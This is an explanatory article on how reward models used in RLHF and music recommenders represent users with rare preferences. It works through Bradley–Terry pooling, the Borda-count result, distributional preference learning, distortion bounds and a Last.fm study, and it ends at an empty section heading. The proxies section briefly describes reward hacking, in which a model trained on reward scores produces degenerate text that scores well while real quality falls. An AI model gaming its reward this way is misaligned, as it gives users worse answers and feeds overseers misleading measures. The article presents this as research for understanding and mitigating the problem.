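# How Reward Models and Recommendation Systems Represent Users with Atypical Preferences

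## How systems learn what people want, and who counts as atypical

Reward models and recommendation systems use records of people's past choices to estimate what they want. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. A recommendation system ranks songs, videos, posts or products for each user. Nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer helpful or a video worth watching, so developers of both systems collect judgements and behaviour from many people and fit a statistical model to the combined data.

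This kind of model fits best where it has the most data. An atypical user is someone whose preferences, behaviour or reactions to a system are rare in the data the system learned from. The system can serve such users poorly even when every step of training works as intended, largely because of how developers turn many people's choices into one set of numbers.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

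Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to mark each answer on a consistent scale. Developers therefore show a rater a prompt and two answers, A and B, and record the choice. To get from choices to scores they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

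P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is 1 point higher and to 0.95 if it is 3 points higher. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

The reward model is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the total if the model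 gave the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave that choice 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that this procedure is logistic regression on score differences.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that a single number captures the quality of an answer and that it doesn't matter which annotator judged it. All raters' judgments go into one score, which shapes the answers every later user of the chatbot receives. The strength of a rater's preference also tends to be lost. Lambert notes that some early projects asked raters to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the marks to a choice of A or B before training.

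### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. Developers first train the language model to answer questions rather than merely continue the text. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalize the language model for drifting from its starting version, because if it is optimized hard enough for the score, it will produce strange or empty text that happens to score well.

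Recommenders rely more on behaviour than on stated judgements. They use a person's past clicks, ratings and viewing, along with those of people with similar histories (collaborative filtering), to predict how the person will respond to each candidate item, then rank the items by these predictions. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the ranking software on the social network X predicts the probability of 15 actions for every post, including a reply, a pause over the post and a block, and combines the probabilities in a weighted score. People choose such weights, and on a video platform examined in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the weights follow the company's business goals.

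### Proxies

Clicks, thumbs-ups, reward model scores and the replies of simulated users are all proxies, measurable quantities that developers use in place of what people actually want or do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines the idea formally. The definition starts from a "base policy", an ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimises anything. A quantity is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal across the situations that arise under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator example, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average vehicle speed, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among typical human drivers.

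The correlation between a proxy and the true goal can break once a system optimises the proxy, because optimisation leads to situations that ordinary behaviour seldom produced. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when the optimised system does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. Lambert describes a typical pattern in RLHF in which the reward model's scores keep climbing while the quality of the answers, as judged by people or separate tests, peaks and then declines. With recommenders, it is sometimes unclear how good the proxy was to begin with. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards.

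A correlation is also an average over people. A proxy can closely track the true goal for four in five users, move in the opposite direction for the rest, and still correlate positively with the goal overall. For those users, the proxy is a bad measure even before any system optimises for it.

### What pooling does to the smaller group

A small example makes the effect exact. Suppose that 80% of users prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, that the other 20% prefer A with probability only 0.2, and that everyone rates equally often. The share of all comparisons that A wins is then

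0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Maximum likelihood gives the same figure. If A wins 76 of 100 comparisons, the win probability that makes this result most likely is 0.76, which the reward model produces by scoring A about 1.15 above B. A model fitted only to the majority would have scored A about 2.2 above B, and one fitted only to the minority would have scored A about 1.4 below B.

The pooled figure is off by 0.14 for the majority and 0.56 for the minority. It understates the majority's preference but reverses the minority's.

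Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove the general statement in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They first show that a reward model without information about the user reproduces the vote share for each pair of answers in its training data. Let m be the majority's share of the comparisons, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the majority and the minority prefer A. The pooled estimate is mp + (1 − m)q, which differs from the majority's own probability by (1 − m) × |p − q| and from the minority's by m × |p − q|. Each group's error is the size of the other group times the gap between them, so the smaller group always has the larger error, and that error grows as the group shrinks. If the majority is 95% instead of 80%, the minority's error in the example rises from 0.56 to 0.665 and the majority's falls from 0.14 to 0.035. Because the people with the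 largest errors are also the fewest, their complaints have little effect on an average.

Training a chatbot on the scores can widen the gap further. A score difference of 1.15 corresponds to a split of 76 to 24 between A and B. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that, without the penalty for drifting, the best strategy for a chatbot in training is to give the top-scoring answer every time, which here is A. With the penalty, the ideal chatbot's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(score / w), where w is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, a weight of 1 preserves the split of 76 to 24, a weight of 0.5 raises A to 91%, and a weight of 0.1 reduces B to about 1 in 100,000.

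*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the starting model can also skew the result, because the penalty carries over any imbalance that model already had. If the starting model favoured A by nine to one, the chatbot would choose A about 97% of the time even with a weight of 1. If the starting model never wrote B, the chatbot would never write it either, however many people voted for B. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", minority opinions disappear from the output.

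Li and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on a trained model, using summaries of Reddit posts and ten raters whose real preferences they replaced with simulated ones. Seven raters, who supplied 71% of the comparisons, preferred the longer of two summaries, and three preferred the shorter. The model was trained without information about the rater, using direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. It ranked the summaries correctly about 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because the two groups had opposite preferences, every pair the model ranked correctly for one group was wrong for the other. Real groups agree on a good deal, so the harm is presumably smaller in most cases.

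Real raters often disagree, though. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual judgements from two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Careless rating explained only a minority of these cases. The most frequent factor was answer length, and others included format, taste in creative writing, and prompts with more than one sensible reading.

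Developers commonly discard the disagreement that the 0.76 in the example preserves. They label each pair with the majority's choice, so a 76 to 24 split is treated as unanimous before training begins. The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Keeping every individual label did not solve the problem in tests by Zhang and colleagues. On new pairs, their reward models favored one answer about as strongly where people disagreed as where they agreed. The proof about vote shares covers only pairs in the training data, but a reward model mostly scores answers that nobody has rated.

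Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness with a different measure. They asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, and compared the estimates with the predictions of a widely used reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Changing the training formula to require a wide gap in scores only where simulated raters mostly agree raised the second correlation to 0.63. The changed model better estimates how the population divides, but it still gives each answer one score, so people with the minority preference receive the same chatbot as before.

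### Four ways of being atypical

The 20% in the example differ from the rest in what they prefer. Users can also be rare in a dataset for other reasons, and a remedy for one kind of rarity may not help with another.

Some people have rare preferences, such as for short, blunt answers where most raters reward long ones, or for music that few others play. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves a hypothetical "average user" who may match nobody, and that the mismatch grows when a person differs from the majority in several ways at once. Arithmetic supports the second point, because tastes that are each fairly common can be very unusual in combination. If 40% of users hold the minority view on each of three unrelated matters, only about 6% hold it on all three.

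Other people want ordinary things but care about one of them far more than most people do. For example, someone with a severe nut allergy needs a recipe to include allergy warnings, while most raters, who have no allergy, mildly prefer it without them. A comparison records only which answer a person chose, so a mild preference counts as much as an urgent need. The allergy is a form of hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgement but that the reward model does not receive.

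A system can also misread what a person does or says. On the video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a clip replays automatically until the viewer scrolls on. A viewer who has put the phone down, or whose hands move slowly, may leave much the same record as a fascinated viewer. The system can misjudge such people even if their tastes are common, because it learned how behaviour relates to wants from people who behave differently.

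In the remaining case, the system correctly infers what a person wants in the moment, but that is a poor guide to the person's own good. For example, a man trying to stop gambling opens every betting video in his feed because he wants to at that moment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views in fast-moving feeds reflect quick emotional reactions more than considered choices. This is true of nearly everyone to some degree, but atypical users are those whose reactions differ widely from their considered choices, with serious consequences. More data about the gambler would not help by itself, because a recommender that predicts his clicks better will show him more betting.

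A person can be atypical in any of these ways without belonging to a demographic minority. The raters who disagreed about length and headings differed over style, and Gârbacea observes that preferences shift with expertise and urgency, so the same person may be typical on a quiet evening and atypical under a deadline. Demography still affects the odds, because raters are, by her account, disproportionately English-speaking, Western and educated, and people outside that population are more likely to have preferences that are scarce in the data. But a developer who checks for unfairness by comparing average satisfaction across age groups or countries is still pooling people with different preferences within each group. The cook with the allergy and the man with the betting videos would be hidden in their own group's average much as they were in the average for everyone.

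## A college advice chatbot that learns to leave out financial aid

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company trains the chatbot with RLHF on its customers' comparisons of answers, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and have no use for the grant, so they prefer answers that cover something else. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most customers get slightly better answers, but low-income students lose advice they needed about paying for college.

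The paper suggests that perhaps 80% of the customers have high incomes, but puts no figures on what they gain or lose. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 to each low-income user and −1 to each high-income user, and that leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of mentioning it is then

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = +1.2.

A company that wanted to do the most good on average would have the chatbot mention the grant. But if every user always picks the answer that is better for them, the answer with the grant wins only 20% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, below the answer without the grant. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before RLHF, afterwards it will mention the grant 20% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and about once in a million answers with a weight of 0.1.

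The size of the benefit does not affect the score. If the grant information were worth 1,000 to each low-income user, the average utility would rise to 199.2, but the score would stay the same.

Real people are less consistent, and how often they choose an answer partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. If users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a high-income user who would lose 1 from the grant answer still picks it 27% of the time, while a low-income user almost always picks it. The grant answer wins 41.5% of comparisons, and its score is only 0.34 below the other answer's. If high-income users lost 0.5 instead of 1, the grant answer would win slightly more than half of comparisons. Raising the benefit to low-income users from 10 to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because they already pick the grant answer nearly every time.

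The company would have trouble noticing the failure from its usual figures. If it asked customers to compare the two chatbots' answers, about 80% would prefer the new one's, which omit the grant, and the change would look like an improvement. The students who lost out might not complain either, since they wouldn't know about the grant.

### Hidden context

Family income is hidden context in this example, because the reward model receives only the question and the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context. The model has to give each answer one score, so it must combine the utilities for all values of z.

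Differences between raters are only one source of hidden context. A rater may also know something that the model isn't given, such as the date. A developer may merge comparisons that raters made under different instructions. The paper counts human error as well, because a lapse of attention changes a judgement without appearing in the data. By this definition, almost every preference dataset has hidden context, including one from a single person.

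The reward model receives the same data whether the 20% of customers who picked the grant answer did so by mistake or because they are poor. The company would be right to disregard mistakes, but disregarding poor customers' preferences does serious harm.

### The scores follow a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule, though the fitted scores are not equal to the Borda counts. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the answers it could be compared with. A count near 1 means that people almost always prefer the answer to the alternatives.

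Maximum likelihood adjusts each answer's score until its predicted share of wins equals its actual share. The predicted share rises with the score, so an answer that won more often against the same competing answers must get a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, though he and several later authors assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices.

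The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any score to any answer. A real reward model computes its scores from the text with one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can violate even unanimity, scoring one answer above another when every rater prefers the other. The Borda result therefore describes the method's target, and a trained model may do worse.

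The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two answers, but with more, an answer's rank depends on which others it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In the table, comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win.

| Answer | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average utility | Borda count without C | Borda count with C |
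|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.499 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.501 | 0.55 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0.34 |

B has the higher average utility and narrowly beats A when they are the only two options. Adding C, which is nobody's favourite, puts A ahead. Almost everyone prefers A to C, but group 1 prefers C to B. B's large lead in group 2 doesn't offset this because every win counts the same regardless of margin.

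How often each answer appears in the comparisons can also change how the answers are ranked. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, after estimating how much respondents valued each option. Changing how often the options appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top option for 136. The effect remains even with an unlimited number of comparisons.

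The Borda count also tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, a third value short ones at 4, and everyone values medium ones at 1. All other values are 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. People with unusual tastes are likely to lose out because others often dislike the answers that suit them best.

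### When the ranking agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, given a mild technical condition, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individual people's differences from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same distribution for every answer. Random slips in judgement might come close to this, but in the grant example the distributions differ. Leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everybody, so nobody differs from the average. With the grant included, low-income users are 8.8 above the average and high-income users are 2.2 below it.

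*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes instead that differences are symmetric around the average. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The paper's method fits the reward model to agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible, whereas standard fitting tries to match the vote shares. In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The simulation did not assume symmetry, so the method can help somewhat even where the proof does not apply. But it would not help the low-income students, because a few students are far above the average and many are slightly below it, and the method would follow the 80%.

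No other method could reliably do better with the same data. A second company might have low-income customers who gain only 1 from the grant information, while the other 80% of its customers lose 1 as before. The average utility of mentioning the grant would then be −0.6, so leaving it out would be the better policy. Both companies collect identical comparisons, 80 to 20 against the grant, so an algorithm that gets the first company right must get the second wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to people who choose with noise. Noisy choices reveal something about the strength of preferences, but different mixtures of strong and weak preferences can still produce the same vote.

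Standard fitting also gives the least weight to the preferences of people who are surest of what they want. Aouad and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, it produces an average of users' utilities, weighted by the variance of each user's choices. The variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each of two answers half the time, and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99 times in 100.

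It isn't clear that a developer should reverse this. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a few people were distressed enough by any mention of evolution, their preferences might determine what a biology tutor tells everyone else. Under average utility, their case is no different from that of the students who need the grant. To tell the two apart, a developer has to know why people feel strongly, and neither comparisons nor utilities contain that information.

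### A distribution of scores instead of one number

A company that can't measure average utility could still try to find out where its customers disagree. Ordinary scores don't show this, because two answers may score similarly whether everyone is nearly indifferent between them or two groups have opposite preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces an answer's single score with a distribution of scores that should reflect how differently people value it.

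In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. To predict a comparison, it treats the two scores as independent draws from two normal distributions and computes the probability that A's draw is higher:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. Training then uses the same loss as an ordinary reward model.

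Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that 76% of people prefer A. Its loss is 0.27 if the rater picks A and 1.43 if the rater picks B. If A's standard deviation were 3, the prediction would fall to 62%, and the losses would be 0.47 and 0.98. A wider spread raises the loss a little each time the expected answer wins and lowers it more each time that answer loses. Training therefore widens the spread for answers that win and lose unpredictably.

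A single pair can't show whether a close vote comes from similar means or from wide spreads. The model has to learn the difference from how an answer does against many others. A mediocre answer loses to good ones and beats bad ones, while a disputed answer sometimes beats excellent ones and sometimes loses to poor ones, depending on who is judging.

The other version divides the range of possible scores into fixed steps and outputs a probability for each step. To predict a comparison, it adds the probabilities of all combinations in which A's step is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal distribution, this version can represent two separate groups, one at each end of the scale.

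Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested distributional preference learning on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, while an option from 0.8 up was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Every option's average utility therefore equaled its number. Ordinary preference learning instead ranked the options by Borda count, which placed those from 0.8 up lower than their average utility would. Distributional preference learning estimated a wide spread of utilities for these options and a narrow spread for the rest.

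To summarise a whole dataset, the paper borrows r² from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within the distributions)

The measure runs from 0 to 1. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across answers and the distributions have an average variance of 1, r² is 0.8, so the content of the answers explains 80% of the variation in how people value them. Under the model, the other 20% is due to hidden context.

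The test on real data used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged about half the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained models on each half separately and on both halves combined, with no labels in the combined data to show which criterion raters had used for each pair.

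| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the combined data the lowest r², so the measure detected the conflict between the instructions. But the researchers had created that conflict and knew to look for it. The table lists an r² of 0.53 for both a deliberate mixture and data with a single instruction, so a developer can't use a fixed threshold to detect such conflicts. Comparisons are meaningful only between datasets measured with the same version. The paper doesn't settle when the estimated distributions are accurate.

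A low r² does not show who disagrees or why, so the college company would not learn that income caused the disagreement, that the dissenters were 20% of its customers, or that they had far more at stake than the rest. Careless rating lowers r² too. A small group may not lower it noticeably, because if 2% of users always disagree with everyone else, the data look much like those from users who all agree but make mistakes 2% of the time. Because r² is an average over all answers, a dispute about one grant would barely affect it in a dataset that covers every aspect of college admissions.

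The spreads of individual answers are more useful for finding such a case. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with the widest spreads and work out what people disagree about. The college company could do this again after release with new comparisons from its users, then ask some of those users about their circumstances. It would have to keep every individual judgement, because reducing each pair to the majority's choice, as developers commonly do, would erase the low-income students' votes and the disagreement the method is meant to detect.

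The paper also found that a reward model that scores each answer by the low end of its distribution is less likely to favour harmful answers, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In the grant example, this scoring method could backfire, because the low end for an answer that includes the grant is the −1 from high-income users, which is worse than the 0 for leaving it out.

### How much the average user can lose

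The grant example shows that RLHF can pick the answer with the lower average utility, but it doesn't show how large the loss can be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility a training method achieves, and call the worst-case value of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, while a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case, users get a third of it.

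They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utilities. A person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5.

If each user supplies a single comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2 for large β. The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. For example, let β be 5, and suppose that 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or almost exactly 50%, of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly, so the data can't be used to identify the special answer. Its average utility is 0.2,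 compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will usually pick one of the others and deliver about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers, A, B and C. A large majority values C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a tiny minority values B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and both A and B usually lose to it. Because of the minority's votes, B loses to C slightly less often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. The starting model hardly ever writes C, and the penalty stops RLHF from making C common, so RLHF is effectively choosing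 between A and B and picks B for its higher score.

When β is 5, a minority of 3% is enough to produce this result, and A would have been about 6 times as good as B on average. When β is 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and A would have been about 500 times as good. If developers also pair answers for comparison in a skewed way, the distortion has no upper limit.

In this example the majority suffers, because the chatbot gives nearly everyone an answer that only a tiny minority wants. Distortion measures the loss to the average user, so high distortion doesn't necessarily mean that a method neglects atypical users.

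Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that doesn't use scores. It trains the chatbot so that its answers would win at least half the votes against those of any other chatbot that stays equally close to the starting model. The method's distortion is about β/2 for large β, which is the best possible guarantee. But it still relies on votes, so in the grant example it would also favor the answer the 80% prefer.

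The exponential result depends on C being common in the comparisons but rare in the starting model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens if the two distributions match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up that case in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF that caps the scores, and find that in what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. Because of the logarithm, even a large mismatch has a limited effect. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3, and for a factor of 1,000 it is about 7.

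If the distributions match, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes RLHF in this case as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", which is a stronger claim than the technical result. RLHF comes close to the best anyone can guarantee from comparisons, but this may still be well below what a developer who knew people's utilities could achieve. The example with the special answer still holds.

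The two papers are therefore compatible, and the reply makes the exponential losses look avoidable. The distributions should nearly match if a developer collects comparisons of the current model's own answers, but they may not if the developer reuses an old public dataset of other models' answers. The dispute changes little for the college company, because its chatbot fails even if the distributions match exactly.

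### Average utility as a goal

So far average utility has been the standard for judging a chatbot, and Shirali and colleagues offer an argument for it. They consider a developer who must train one chatbot for everybody using only people's comparisons of answers. Comparisons reveal only the differences between one person's utilities, so adding 5 to all of them would change none of that person's choices. The developer's ranking of answers should not depend on such an arbitrary constant, and Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets this requirement. If everyone has the same weight, the sum ranks answers by average utility. Maximising the worst-off group's reward does not meet the requirement, because adding a constant to one group's utilities can change which group is worst off.

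The proof doesn't determine what weights to use. Shirali and colleagues write that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and that the choice is a social and policy question as well as a technical one. The argument also depends on the developer having only comparisons. A developer with independent evidence of how well off people are could compare those levels too.

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to determine even the plain average. One remedy is to record which judgements came from the same person. Suppose a vote between two answers is tied. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the users may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. If the developer asks each person twice, indifferent people will repeat their first reply only half the time, while people who choose their favourite 99% of the time will repeat theirs 98% of the time. Shirali and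 colleagues use pairs of judgements like these to estimate how much preferences vary, and then correct the training formula. The correction brings the chatbot closer to the average but doesn't guarantee that it will match it.

If every type of user judges every pair, a developer can in principle recover the average exactly. When Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, agreement between the reward model and the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Their method learns only from pairs on which all the types agree, and they prove that with more than three types, no method of the same kind can use the other pairs. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which requires knowing or inferring each user's type.

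Repeated answers are also hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the number of times a developer must repeat a comparison with the same user and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the developer wants to detect. This growth is slow, but existing data lack even modest repetition. A dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes did not repeat the same question. The proof also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person may remember their first answer and give it again.

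Repetition measures the strength of a preference by how often someone's choices change, so it works least well for the people with the most at stake. A student who gains 10 from the grant information would pick the other answer about once in 22,000 tries, and no practical number of repeats could distinguish that student from one who gains 100. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead uses the time people take to decide, on the theory that strong preferences produce quick choices. It shows that this can recover average utility from anonymous raters if a standard psychological model of decision-making holds. However, a slow reader's preferences might appear weaker than they are.

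Suppose the college company solved these problems and maximised average utility. Its chatbot would mention the grant, because a benefit of 10 to a fifth of users outweighs a loss of 1 to the rest. If the benefit were only 3, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.2, so the chatbot would leave it out, even though each low-income student would lose three times as much as each richer student gained. The benefit needed to break even rises as low-income students become rarer, from 4 when they are 20% of users to 19 when they are 5%.

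An average also doesn't show how utility is spread across users. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, so a company that looks only at the average has no reason to prefer either. The conflict in the grant example arises because the chatbot gives everyone the same answer. It could instead ask students about their family's income and mention the grant to those who might qualify.

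## Music listeners with unusual tastes

A streaming service can rank songs separately for each listener, so unlike the college company, it doesn't have to choose one answer for everybody. It could in principle serve people with opposite tastes well. But listeners with unusual tastes still tend to get worse recommendations, because the service bases each person's ranking on what other people have played.

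### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends music using only a record of who played what. One version finds the listeners whose histories most resemble a person's own and recommends what those listeners play. Commercial services mostly use a model-based version, according to *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (Bauer and Schedl, 2019). A common model is matrix factorisation, which gives every listener and every artist a short list of numbers. To predict how much a listener will play an artist, it multiplies their two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training chooses the numbers to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual plays.

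In the table below, 0 means the listener never plays the artist, 10 means they play the artist constantly, and a question mark means they haven't come across the artist yet.

| Listener | Pop act | Metal band | Folk singer 1 | Folk singer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Cara | 6 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 8 | ? |

Two numbers for each listener and each artist are enough to reproduce the first three rows exactly. The pop act gets (2, 0), the metal band (0, 2), the first folk singer (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). Ana gets (4, 0), Ben (0, 4) and Cara (3, 1). The prediction for Cara and the second folk singer is 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is plausible, since Cara listens to a lot of pop and a little metal.

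Dev loves folk and would play the second singer as often as the first. Suppose thousands of other listeners resemble Ana, Ben and Cara, so his plays hardly affect the artists' numbers. The numbers that fit him best are (1.6, 0). With these, the model predicts 3.2 for the pop act, 1.6 for the first folk singer, and 0 for both the metal band and the second folk singer. It ranks an act he never plays above the singer he plays all the time, and it ranks the singer he would love joint last. Its predictions are personalised, but they can only combine the two patterns it learned from other people's listening.

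A third number could represent a taste for folk. But the model can learn that the two singers belong together only from people who play both, and its data includes hardly any such people. Training also assigns extra numbers to the tastes that reduce the total error most. If 1,000 jazz fans share 20 artists whom nobody else plays, 10 folk fans share another 20, and all the fans play their group's artists equally often, a number devoted to jazz removes 100 times as much squared error as one devoted to folk. Reward models that adapt to each user have the same difficulty with a user whom few others resemble.

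### The Last.fm study

Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, measured the effect of popularity bias on Last.fm listeners. They used a public dataset of 1.1 billion plays by more than 120,000 users. Each user had a "mainstreaminess" score, which measured the overlap between their listening and that of all users in the dataset combined. They selected the 1,000 users with the lowest scores, 1,000 around the median and the 1,000 with the highest. Together these 3,000 users had played about 353,000 artists.

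A person with a low score may still have common tastes in their own country. Bauer and Schedl give the example of the Finnish band Stam1na, whose fans are listening to national hits in Finland but are a niche audience on a global platform.

Kowald and colleagues trained six algorithms on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. One recommended artists at random, one recommended the most popular artists to everyone, and one predicted plays from averages for the user and the artist. Two relied on similar listeners, and the last used non-negative matrix factorisation. Every algorithm except the random one recommended more popular artists more often, though this pattern was weaker for matrix factorisation.

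For the four personalised algorithms, the researchers also measured the average gap between predicted and actual plays, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Mainstreaminess | User and artist averages | Similar listeners | Similar listeners plus averages | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43.0 | 49.8 | 46.6 | 38.5 |
| Medium | 33.9 | 42.5 | 37.6 | 30.6 |
| High | 40.7 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 37.3 |

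The low group had the largest error every time. The differences were statistically significant but modest, with the low group's error 3% to 8% above the high group's. The medium group had the smallest error by a wide margin, probably because its members had played about 715 artists each, compared with around 500 in the other two groups. A long listening history seems to have mattered at least as much as common tastes.

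### Popularity bias and mainstream bias

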